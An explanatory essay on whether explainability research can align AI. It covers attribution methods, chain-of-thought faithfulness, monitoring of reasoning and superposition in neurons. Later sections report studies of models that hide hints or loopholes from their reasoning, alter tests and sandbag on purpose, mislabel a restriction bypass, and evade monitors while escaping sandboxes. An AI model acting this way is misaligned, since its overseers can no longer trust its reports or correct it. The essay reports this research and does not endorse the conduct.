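# Whether explainability research will help align AI with human values, and whether AI will remain a black box

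## What "black box", "explanation" and "aligned goals" mean

Explainability is the effort to give people understandable reasons for an artificial intelligence (AI) system's outputs. Alignment means that an AI system pursues the aims its developers or society intend, including in situations its training did not cover. Many people expect progress in explainability to bring alignment. They think that once researchers can say what a system computes, developers will find it easier to give it goals that fit human values, and the public will stop distrusting "black box" machines.

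*Explainable AI* (Davey, 2017), which predates today's chatbots, reports the computer scientist Dan Weld's view that people should be able to find the mistakes in a system's reasoning, learn why the system makes them and work towards correcting them, and that trust would grow out of that exchange. Whether this holds depends partly on what the terms mean, and "black box" covers several different complaints.

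### Three senses of "black box"

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs are visible, but the people who rely on it cannot follow how it works. It can be *secret*, when its owner will not show how it works; *unreadable*, when the numbers inside it are visible but nobody can make sense of them; or *unpredictable*, when people understand the parts well but still cannot tell what the whole will do.

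Credit scores are the standard example of secrecy. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which did not give the customer meaningful information about the logic behind it. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says that such a customer can demand a description of the procedure and principles actually applied, clear enough to show which personal data were used and how. A company that claims the information contains trade secrets must give it to a court or supervisory authority, which then decides how much the customer may see.

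Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, has since made its full scoring formula public. The old score drew on 250 criteria, according to IamExpat's *What are the new changes to Germany’s SCHUFA credit score system?*, and critics had long called it opaque. The new one, in use since March 2026, adds up points for twelve criteria on a scale from 100 to 999, and SCHUFA says consumers can calculate their own score without statistical expertise. This change required no scientific discovery, because SCHUFA only had to decide to publish the formula and make it simple enough for publication to be useful.

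Even so, vzbv (2026), the federation of German consumer organisations, reports complaints from people who cannot follow their new scores. One consumer's rating had dropped to "good" although they could see no worsening in their finances. These complaints cannot show how common the problem is, because they come from people with a grievance. They are consistent with the European court's remark that handing over an algorithm is not in itself an intelligible explanation. Virginia Tech's *Reading Group Summary* (2019) condenses Burrell's essay on opacity in machine learning, which counts technical illiteracy as a separate form of opacity because reading code is a specialised skill. An engineer can therefore understand a scoring system that is opaque to the people it scores.

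An open-weight language model, by contrast, is hard to understand even though its weights are public. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold most of what a model has learned. According to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, a developer who posts them lets anyone with enough hardware run the model privately or modify it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI did this in July 2026 with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. A person reading one per second would need almost 90,000 years to get through them. An open-weight release may still leave the training data and development history undisclosed, but Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the training data, code and intermediate versions of their smaller models along with the weights. This usefully lets outsiders trace a model's written reasoning back to the texts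 it learned from, but they still cannot tell from the weights why the model gave one answer rather than another.

A chess engine can be unpredictable even to people who understand how it works. The IBM programmers who wrote Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov, knew how it chose its moves but could not predict what they would be. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* explains that anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves. The programmers did know that it would try to win, so they could be surer of the result than of any single move. This kind of unpredictability comes with skill, and explaining how a system works will not remove it.

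Newer engines are partly unreadable as well. Stockfish, a leading open-source engine, dropped its handwritten rules for evaluating positions in version 16.1, released in 2024, and now relies on neural networks for this. The current version, Stockfish 19, was trained on hundreds of billions of positions. Players still use the engine for analysis, with good reason, because its strength is easy to test. People also wrote the program around the network to search for winning moves, whereas nobody writes an aim into a language model in that way.

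### How a language model works

A language model is a program that predicts text. It first cuts its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers for each one. In Kimi K3, each list has 7,168 numbers (*GC-MoE K3*, 2026). The lists then pass through a stack of *layers* (93 in K3).

Each layer in the standard design has two parts. The first, attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, so that "it" can pick up what "it" refers to. The second, a small network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's list separately. Neither part replaces the list it receives. Each computes a new list of the same length and adds it on. If *x* is a token's list when it enters the layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

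*x′* = *x* + attention(*x*, earlier tokens)

*x″* = *x′* + MLP(*x′*)

and *x″* goes on to the next layer. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of research articles from the AI company Anthropic, calls this running sum the *residual stream*: every part takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. After the last layer, a final step turns the list into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

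The numbers a model computes while processing text are called *activations*. The weights stay the same for every text, but the activations change, and most methods for looking inside a model start with the activations. K3 has 93 layers, and counting one list of 7,168 activations per layer gives about 667,000 numbers for a single token. Most layers in K3 also have 896 alternative sub-networks, or "experts", and a router chooses 16 of them for each token. About 104 billion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights take part in processing any one token, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Some connections also let later layers draw directly on the streams of earlier ones.

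A model's weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them. The model receives real text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, and the training program computes the error as −log *p*. A probability of 0.25 gives an error of about 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The program works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would have reduced the error, adjusts all the weights accordingly, and repeats this on more text. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in the main stage, then on selected mathematics and code and on long documents. They then trained it on worked examples of good answers, on pairs of better and worse answers, and with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

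Programmers never write a rule for adding numbers or for declining a request politely. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei uses a colleague's phrase to describe such systems as "grown more than they are built". For example, when researchers trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, it learned a method built on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, instead of carrying digits as a person might. The researchers worked this out only afterwards.

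The same applies to any aims a model acquires. Training scores outputs, and different aims can produce the same high-scoring output. A model that gives honest answers because they are true will look identical to one that gives them because graders like them, as long as the graders can tell honest answers from dishonest ones. Cold Takes' *High-level hopes for AI alignment* calls this way of building AI "black-box trial-and-error" and warns that it could produce systems that plan towards ends nobody intended.

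### Explainability and interpretability

Davey describes a system that researchers trained both to recognise birds in photographs and to write captions. Asked why it had identified a toucan, it could answer that the bird had a huge, colourful bill. That answer sounds plausible, but the network might have relied on the foliage behind the bird and mentioned the bill only because captions of toucans usually do. The explanation would then lack *faithfulness*, which is the degree to which an explanation matches the causes of the output.

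Different people need different explanations of an AI system. Jessica Newman, in Brookings' *Explainability won't save AI*, contrasts a developer, who may want dashboards showing how a model behaves under many hypothetical conditions, with a loan applicant, who may only want to know that they lost points for a late payment. Newman also lists four purposes for explainable AI from each of three communities: engineers, those who deploy systems (with DARPA, the US defence research agency, as the source) and policymakers. These purposes include improving performance, guarding against bias and meeting regulations. The engineers' list includes better control, but none of the lists includes finding out what goals a system has, so anyone who looks to explainability for alignment wants something that these communities did not set out to provide.

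*Interpretability* is the study of what a model computes internally, whoever the audience is. Its most ambitious branch, *mechanistic interpretability*, tries to reverse-engineer the computation by breaking the network into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and testing it. Sharkey and colleagues set a demanding standard: understanding a network means being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it more precisely. The toucan caption would have to meet that standard too. If the bill really caused the model's answer, painting it out of the photograph should change the answer.

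The two efforts can succeed separately. A loan applicant may not understand a correct account of a circuit inside the lending model, yet may be satisfied with a false reason. Alignment requires faithful explanations, because a developer who acts on a false one will correct the wrong thing.

### Alignment and controllability

*Controllability* is people's ability to direct, correct or stop a system, whatever its aims. Controllability and alignment can each exist without the other, but they are easy to confuse because a system with both causes no problems.

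Whether an AI system is aligned is a separate question from whether people can control it. Suppose a company trains a customer-service assistant to close as many complaints as possible, and the assistant learns to close complaints it has not resolved. It is misaligned, even though it is fully controllable because staff can pause, overrule or retrain it whenever they like. A space probe with a failed radio receiver can't be corrected, but it is still aligned with the mission team's aims if its software steers exactly as the team wants. Losing contact does no harm until the team finds an error in its own instructions or changes its mind about the destination.

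Some safety measures control an AI system without changing its goals. Weld, in the conversation with Davey, wanted AI systems to get a person's approval before carrying out an unfamiliar plan, because a system will sooner or later reach its objective in a way its designers did not expect. This protects people only if the person approving the plan can see what is wrong with it. The company in the example can switch its system off but has no reason to until somebody notices that the complaints are still open. Even if explanations never led to better goals, they could help people notice such problems.

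### The argument and the forecast

With the terms fixed, the case for expecting explainability research to align AI comes down to four premises.

1. **Explanations can be true to what a large network computes.** They have to be faithful as well as plausible, and in models the size of Kimi K3, not only in networks that add hours on a clock.
2. **A network's goals are among the things that researchers can explain in this way.** Finding the part of a network that responds to toucans does not guarantee that "wants the grader's approval" is there to be found in the same form.
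3. **Developers can correct a goal once they have found it, and the method of finding it stays reliable in use.** The second half matters as much as the first. Developers who retrain a model until a detector falls silent may have removed the goal, or they may have removed only the sign that the detector picks up.
4. **This knowledge is what alignment now lacks.** If the harder problem is that people disagree about which aims a system should have, or that companies release systems whose flaws they already know, a perfect view of the inside will change less than its advocates hope.

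Each premise can be true to a degree, and the less true it is, the weaker the conclusion. A tool that exposes half of a model's bad aims would be well worth having, provided that nobody treats a clean result as proof of safety. The second premise also depends on the first, and the third on the second, because explanations that are unfaithful in general will be unfaithful about goals, and developers cannot deliberately correct a goal they have misidentified.

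The forecast is that distrust of AI as a "black box" will fade within about ten years, by the end of 2036. It concerns people's attitudes, and it could come true or fail whether or not the four premises hold. Chess players already rely on an engine whose judgements nobody can interpret. Understanding a system can also lead people to distrust it. Newman recalls the students in England who learned that a simple algorithm had set their exam grades partly on their schools' past results, which favoured rich schools. They protested in the streets because they understood how it worked. In 2025, Amodei bet that a reliable "MRI for AI" would arrive within five to ten years, but that bet is about the instrument, not public trust. For such an instrument to make the forecast come true, people who will never operate it would have to believe what its operators tell them.

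## When an explanation given with an answer is true

The case for explainability assumes that explanations can accurately describe what a large network computes. Most explanations that people see come with an answer. Some rank the parts of the input by how much they mattered, like the list of factors that lowered a credit score. Others are texts the model writes, and since late 2024 leading language models have usually worked through hard questions in writing before answering. Researchers can check both kinds against the model's behavior.

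### Faithfulness and plausibility

The caption that named a toucan's bill could have been plausible without being faithful. Plausibility is how convincing people find an explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what caused the output. Researchers can measure plausibility with a survey, but not faithfulness, because the people answering do not know what caused the output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) makes this point and warns against treating human readers' approval as evidence that an explanation is correct. People may simply approve of the reasons they would have given.

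Measuring whether an explanation is faithful requires an experiment that changes both the inputs it mentions and those it leaves out. If a lender's system gives a late payment as its reason for refusing a loan, and that explanation is faithful, deleting the late payment from the application should improve the score, while changing the applicant's postcode, which the explanation does not mention, should have no effect. A faithful explanation therefore helps people predict what the model will do in new cases, which alignment requires.

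No usable explanation is completely faithful. A full account of why Kimi K3 produced its next word would have to include every activation, and there are too many for anyone to read. A readable explanation has to leave out nearly all of them, so it can be right about one question and badly misleading about another.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each part of the input (a word, a patch of an image, an applicant's income) a number for its contribution to the output. Two methods dominate. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *"Why Should I Trust You?"*. It needs no access to the weights. To explain how a classifier sorted an email, the program makes many copies of the email with random words deleted, runs the classifier on each copy and records the outputs. It then fits a simple weighted sum to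 those outputs, giving most influence to the copies closest to the original. If *f* is the classifier, *g* the weighted sum and π(*z*) the closeness of copy *z* to the original, the program looks for the *g* that minimises

Σ π(*z*) · [*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

where Ω(*g*) is a penalty that keeps the number of words small. The weights in *g* are the explanation.

An explanation can expose real faults. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism, and got 94% of new posts right. For one post, LIME attributed much of the prediction to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. This gave the researchers a reason to check the training data, which confirmed that "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, almost all of them in the atheism group.

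Shapley values come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a group's earnings among members who contribute unequally, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the widely used SHAP method on them. Imagine the features joining one at a time, starting from a baseline input in which all of them are absent. Each feature gets credit for the change in the output when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order of joining. For feature *i* out of *n*,

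φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] · [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. The values always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

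This can leave a lot undetermined. Suppose an AI agent decides whether to delete a file. Let *a* = 1 if a user asks for the deletion and *b* = 1 if the file's owner agrees. The output is the probability that the agent deletes the file. One agent computes "*a* AND *b*", so it deletes the file only when both hold. Another computes 0.5*a* + 0.5*b*, so it deletes the file with probability 0.5 when only one holds. Both agents delete the file at (1,1) and keep it at the baseline (0,0), and the task is to explain the difference.

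For the AND agent, if *a* is added first, the output stays at 0 until *b* is added and raises it to 1, so *b* gets all the credit. In the opposite order, *a* gets all the credit, so each feature averages 0.5. For the averaging agent, each feature adds 0.5 in either order, so the attributions are the same. An agent that computes "*a* OR *b*" also gets these attributions.

| Agent | Output at (0,0) | Output at (1,0) | Output at (0,1) | Output at (1,1) | Attributions at (1,1) |
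|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* AND *b* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.5*a* + 0.5*b* | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| *a* OR *b* | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

At (1,0), where a user asks but the owner has not agreed, the AND agent never deletes the file, the averaging agent deletes it half the time, and the OR agent always deletes it. The attributions would not help someone decide which agent to trust with other people's files.

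LIME also gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 for every agent when it is fitted to all four inputs and treats them as equally close. The weighted sum matches the averaging agent exactly but is off by 0.25 at every input for the other two. A user who sees only the weights can't notice this difference.

The attributions also depend on the baseline, even when the agent stays the same. If "absent" means that the owner has agreed and the user has not yet asked, the baseline becomes (0,1), and the AND agent's deletion at (1,1) gets attributions of 1 for the request and 0 for the owner's agreement. Both answers are arithmetically correct, but they answer different questions, and the reader can't tell which question from the scores alone.

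Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For model families as flexible as neural networks, Shapley values and related methods can fail to beat random guessing when people use them to infer how a model would respond to a changed input. The theorem does not establish how often that happens in practice. The paper recommends deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on the relevant inputs. In the example above, a single query at (1,0) distinguishes all the agents.

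### Sanity checks, DARPA's programme and readable models

For images, attribution usually takes the form of a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several ways of drawing such maps by replacing the network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the trained weights are replaced. The maps from plain gradients, which measure how much a tiny change in each pixel would change the score, did change. Those from guided backpropagation, a popular refinement, hardly changed when the researchers randomised the later layers, and still showed a crisp outline of the object.

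In a second check, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which left nothing sensible to learn, and some methods still produced much the same maps. They compared these maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network. People had found the maps convincing because they outlined the bird. A method that fails these checks can't be used as evidence of what the network learned, though passing them doesn't prove that a method is faithful.

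DARPA announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016 and funded university and industry teams from 2017 to 2021 to build models that users could understand and trust to the right degree, without losing accuracy. *DARPA's explainable AI (XAI) program* (2021), a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, including the programme's managers, reports that users generally preferred systems that gave explanations. Explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help, and the effort of reading them could make performance worse. The paper concludes that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. Most of these findings concern how people use explanations rather than whether the explanations match what the models computed.

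Cynthia Rudin objected to the whole approach in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin argued that if an explanation matched a model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which ones. Rudin also pointed out that a chart in DARPA's announcement, which showed accuracy falling as models become easier to understand, wasn't based on any data.

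Rudin's main example concerned COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts have used to estimate whether someone will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than 130 pieces of information, but a list of three rules using only age, sex and the number of earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately. Anyone can apply such a list by hand, see that it uses sex and argue about whether it should. The new SCHUFA score follows the same principle.

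Rudin's advice is sound for lending and bail, where the input is a table of meaningful columns and a readable model is available, but nobody has built a readable model that can do what large language models do. A paragraph of English isn't divided into ages and counts the way a criminal record is, and no one knows how to write down rules for translating it or continuing it sensibly. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried a middle course at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small language models with nearly all weights fixed at zero, and found that the remaining connections formed much smaller and clearer circuits for simple tasks. However, these models needed roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of equal ability. People who rely on language models are therefore left with explanations made after the fact.

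### Attribution for language models

Exact Shapley values for 20 features require the model's output on 1,048,576 subsets, and for 1,000 features the number of subsets has 302 digits. A prompt can contain thousands of tokens, so researchers sample subsets or look for shortcuts. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) started from the attention weights, which record how strongly each part of the attention mechanism draws on each earlier token. Averaging these weights is known to be unreliable, so they deleted parts of some prompts, measured how the output changed, and used the results to learn which weights predict a real effect. Their method matched approaches that rely on many deletions, with much less computation.

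Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025) addressed the problem that the file-deleting agents illustrate. Their method, *SPEX*, looks for interactions, meaning cases in which two or more parts of the input matter jointly. For two features the interaction is

*f*(1,1) − *f*(1,0) − *f*(0,1) + *f*(0,0)

which comes to 1 for the AND agent, 0 for the averaging agent and −1 for the OR agent, so it separates them where the Shapley values could not. Earlier interaction methods could handle about 20 features. SPEX handles about 1,000, because in practice only a few interactions matter. On long prompts it reconstructed the model's outputs up to 20% more accurately than methods that score each feature alone.

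These advances make attribution more faithful, but it still holds the model fixed and divides the credit for an output among the parts of the input. If an agent has learned to seek its grader's approval, that aim is in the weights and influences the response to every prompt. Attribution can't give the aim any credit because it isn't part of the input. At best, an investigator may notice that words about grading keep getting high scores and suspect that the agent is seeking approval.

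### A model's written reasoning

Written reasoning seems to offer more, since a model can write about its plans as well as its input. The *chain of thought* is the text a reasoning model produces before its answer. It is more likely to be faithful than a caption written afterwards, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. When a calculation needs more steps than one pass through the model's layers allows, the model has to write down intermediate results, much as a person multiplying large numbers does on paper, so the text is part of the computation.

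But a model can also write text that plays no part in producing its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested for this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. Some hints were innocent, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured an answer. Others were suspect, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answer. The researchers kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance. Since only the hint differed between the two versions, it had caused the switch, and faithful reasoning would have mentioned using it.

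| Share of cases in which the reasoning disclosed the hint | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types of hint | 25% | 39% |
| Hint presented as unauthorised access | 41% | 19% |

Claude's reasoning was longer when it left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens compared with about 1,440 when it disclosed the hint, and it often contained an elaborate argument for the hinted answer. Further reinforcement learning on hard problems made disclosure more common at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings with a planted loophole that rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to use the loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

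These rates show that reasoning without any sign of a bad motive is weak evidence that the motive is absent. They do not show that written reasoning is useless, partly because the hints were so easy to use. A model can copy an answer from a professor's remark without working anything out, so it did not need to write the hint down. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made the bad behaviour harder. When the models needed several steps to carry it out, they wrote those steps down and a monitor could see them.

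### Useful without being complete

A safety team watching an AI agent needs enough evidence to catch serious misbehaviour, not a full account of each decision. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the broader idea of *monitorability*, which it defines as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A model's reasoning can be unfaithful in one respect and still be useful for monitoring. For example, a model might omit its real motive for deleting a log file but still write that it will delete the file.

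In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from several leading AI companies and research groups made the best-known case for using a model's written reasoning to monitor it. They called this a unique opportunity for safety but warned that the written reasoning may look harmless while the incriminating part stays hidden, as Live Science reports in *AI could soon think in ways we don't even understand*. They argue that a model has to write down some of its reasoning on hard enough tasks and often does so anyway on easier ones. Both patterns depend on the particular model and can weaken.

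There is good evidence that monitoring a model's reasoning worked on models from 2025. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for cheating on programming tasks, such as altering the tests instead of fixing the code. A monitor that read the reasoning caught about 95% of the cheating, compared with about 60% for one that saw only the actions. *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, tested agents that attempted a hidden side task while doing their main job. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the share of attempts that monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR's possible explanations are that it had only summaries of Claude's reasoning and that the monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions.

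A model's written reasoning can also reveal that its output is misleading. In tests of whether a model would continue sabotage already under way, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, was significantly more likely than Claude Opus 4.6 to give outputs that misrepresented its reasoning. Investigators could see the mismatch only because the reasoning was more truthful than the output. In the hint experiments, the reasoning itself was misleading, so neither text can always be relied on to check the other.

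### What models no longer need to write

If a model can solve a problem without writing out its working, the first part of the argument no longer holds for that problem. AISI tested this by having models answer mathematics questions with no written working. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report. The limit for the models AISI had tested before was about six minutes.

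Another test covered a wider range of tasks, including puzzles that need several steps in sequence. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates how long a task, measured in human working time, Astra can complete half the time without written reasoning. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from eight minutes to an hour, because Astra solved nearly every task and left few failures from which to estimate its limit. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass seven minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

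OpenAI does not plan to offer a version of Astra with its reasoning switched off. The ability still matters in ordinary use, because a model that can do 30 minutes' worth of a problem silently can leave those steps out of what it writes. Anthropic reports a change in the same direction for Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves more problems without writing out its reasoning. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable, which is open to all users and has stronger safeguards against misuse (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

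Models have also gained more control over the text they do write. Researchers measure this by giving a model a problem and an instruction about how to write its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. In March 2026, 13 models followed such instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time in a study by OpenAI and several universities, according to Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. Six months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported 60.9% for Astra on reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5.

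In one example from the system card, Astra received a history question and an instruction to think about anything else in its reasoning. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, and then answered the question correctly. Astra's activations produced the answer, and the written reasoning doesn't seem to explain it. The question only required recalling a name, which needs no intermediate steps, so the example doesn't show that Astra could do the same with a long proof. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can use unrelated text to hide reasoning that a task requires.

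Anthropic's models show a similar trend. Anthropic rated Mythos 5.1 among the most capable models it had tested at controlling the contents of its reasoning. The blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the company considers Mythos 5.2's covert abilities stronger than those of earlier models, but not strong enough to change its judgement that the risk is low.

### How well monitors did in 2026

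A model that can leave things out may not do so in practice. OpenAI tested this more directly by having Sol act as a monitor and answer questions about what another model had done. In one test, the researchers changed something in the task, such as adding a hint, and the monitor had to tell whether the change had influenced the answer. In another, the monitor had to judge whether a model had cheated on a coding task. The score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, so a monitor that flags everything scores zero.

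Astra scored lower than Sol for most lengths of reasoning, both when the monitor read only the reasoning and when it saw everything. Most of the gap arose because Astra wrote less reasoning, and sometimes none. Where Astra's reasoning was as long as Sol's, much of the gap disappeared. Chen and colleagues found a different failure, in which misleading reasoning was longer than honest reasoning.

That older failure also appeared in a set of health questions. A patient's stated opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like independent grounds for them, and writing more did not help. Yet Astra's final answers cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. On some impossible coding tasks, Astra described a workaround as routine code cleanup, while Sol had written more openly that it was bypassing a restriction. OpenAI does not treat the milder wording as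 proof of deliberate concealment.

Monitors given only actions and outputs did better on Astra than on Sol, partly because Astra was worse at hiding a forbidden act in its output. When OpenAI instructed Astra to carry out sabotage and conceal it, Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past a monitor given only its reasoning. A monitor with access to the full record, tuned to catch as much as possible, missed almost nothing. Deliberate underperformance on tests was harder to detect. Astra could do it without being caught, and an observer who sees only a wrong answer cannot easily tell whether it was intentional.

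OpenAI released Astra despite these results because it judged the model better aligned than Sol. In a rerun of 54,218 internal programming tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 serious actions by Astra and 73 by Sol. Many such actions, like deleting data without permission, are visible whatever the model writes, so the improvement is probably real. But OpenAI's tests indicate that monitors miss more when they watch Astra, so some of the drop may come from missed actions, and the comparison doesn't show how much. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concludes that developers need ways to audit alignment beyond reading a model's reasoning.

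AISI reached a similar view across companies. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to oversee AI was likely to change. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) draws on pre-release tests of models.

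In one of those tests, the monitor could check only the models' actions, not their reasoning. AISI instructed the models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts by a pre-release Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm. Earlier models stayed below 15%. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly every case that required the most complicated actions. AISI had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the figure measures what the model can do on request and is weak evidence of how often it would try.

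In a November 2026 study described by the Russian business magazine Инк, OpenAI examined the change from GPT-5 to Astra. It attributed the loss of transparency to design choices, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. It also found that models with more control over their reasoning were not always better at evading monitors, so such control is only a warning sign. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but the extra text makes every request slower and more expensive. Developers can therefore influence how much of a model's reasoning people can read, but they have a commercial reason to choose less. OpenAI is now investigating alternatives, including monitors that read a model's activations directly.

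## Whether large networks are opaque by nature

A monitor that reads activations directly would not depend on what a model writes, but someone would have to know what the activations mean. For years, most researchers who studied activations one at a time were discouraged by the results. Networks may store information in a way that people cannot follow, in which case better instruments will not help much, or the instruments may have been poor and researchers may have been asking the wrong questions. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, who had helped establish the pessimistic view, argued for the optimistic one, and researchers still dispute how much of it is right.

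### Neurons with several meanings

The neuron is the obvious unit to study. Each neuron in an MLP multiplies the numbers in a token's list by its own weights and adds up the results. In the simplest design, it outputs this total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. Researchers say that a neuron fires when its output is well above zero. The MLP then adds a fixed list of numbers, scaled by the neuron's output, to the token's list. If every neuron fired for exactly one concept, people could understand a network by writing down what makes each neuron fire, though this would be slow.

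Early attempts to do this went badly. InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google built in 2014, has a neuron that fires for both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model, one neuron fired for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic* (having several meanings) and neurons with one meaning *monosemantic*. Polysemantic neurons make poor alarms because they fire for unrelated things. If a neuron fires for both lies and Korean, an alarm attached to it will go off whenever somebody writes in Korean, and the people watching will soon ignore it.

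The leading explanation has been *superposition*. A network has to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, and most concepts are absent from most text. The hypothesis is that the network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular combination of neurons, and that these directions overlap.

Suppose that two neurons have to represent three concepts: cat, car and fruit. The outputs of the two neurons can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. (In this example they can be negative.) Each concept gets an arrow of length 1 from the origin, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart:

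cat = (1, 0), car = (−1/2, √3/2), fruit = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network represents several concepts at once by adding their arrows. A later layer reads one concept by multiplying each of the point's coordinates by the matching coordinate of that concept's arrow and adding the results. For two arrows of length 1, the result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is −0.5 at 120 degrees.

| Concepts active | Reading for cat | Reading for car | Reading for fruit |
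|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Cat, car and fruit | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only cat is active, the reading for car is −0.5 when it should be 0. The network can correct this error by treating every negative reading as zero. When cat and car are both active, each reads 0.5 instead of 1, and that correction does not help. When all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is 0.

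The arrangement works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. If each one occurs independently in 1% of tokens, a token that contains "cat" also contains at least one of the other two about 2% of the time. If each occurs in half of all tokens, the figure is 75%. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a tighter arrangement, with five concepts in two neurons, in which "dog" and "heart" together might be misread as "apple".

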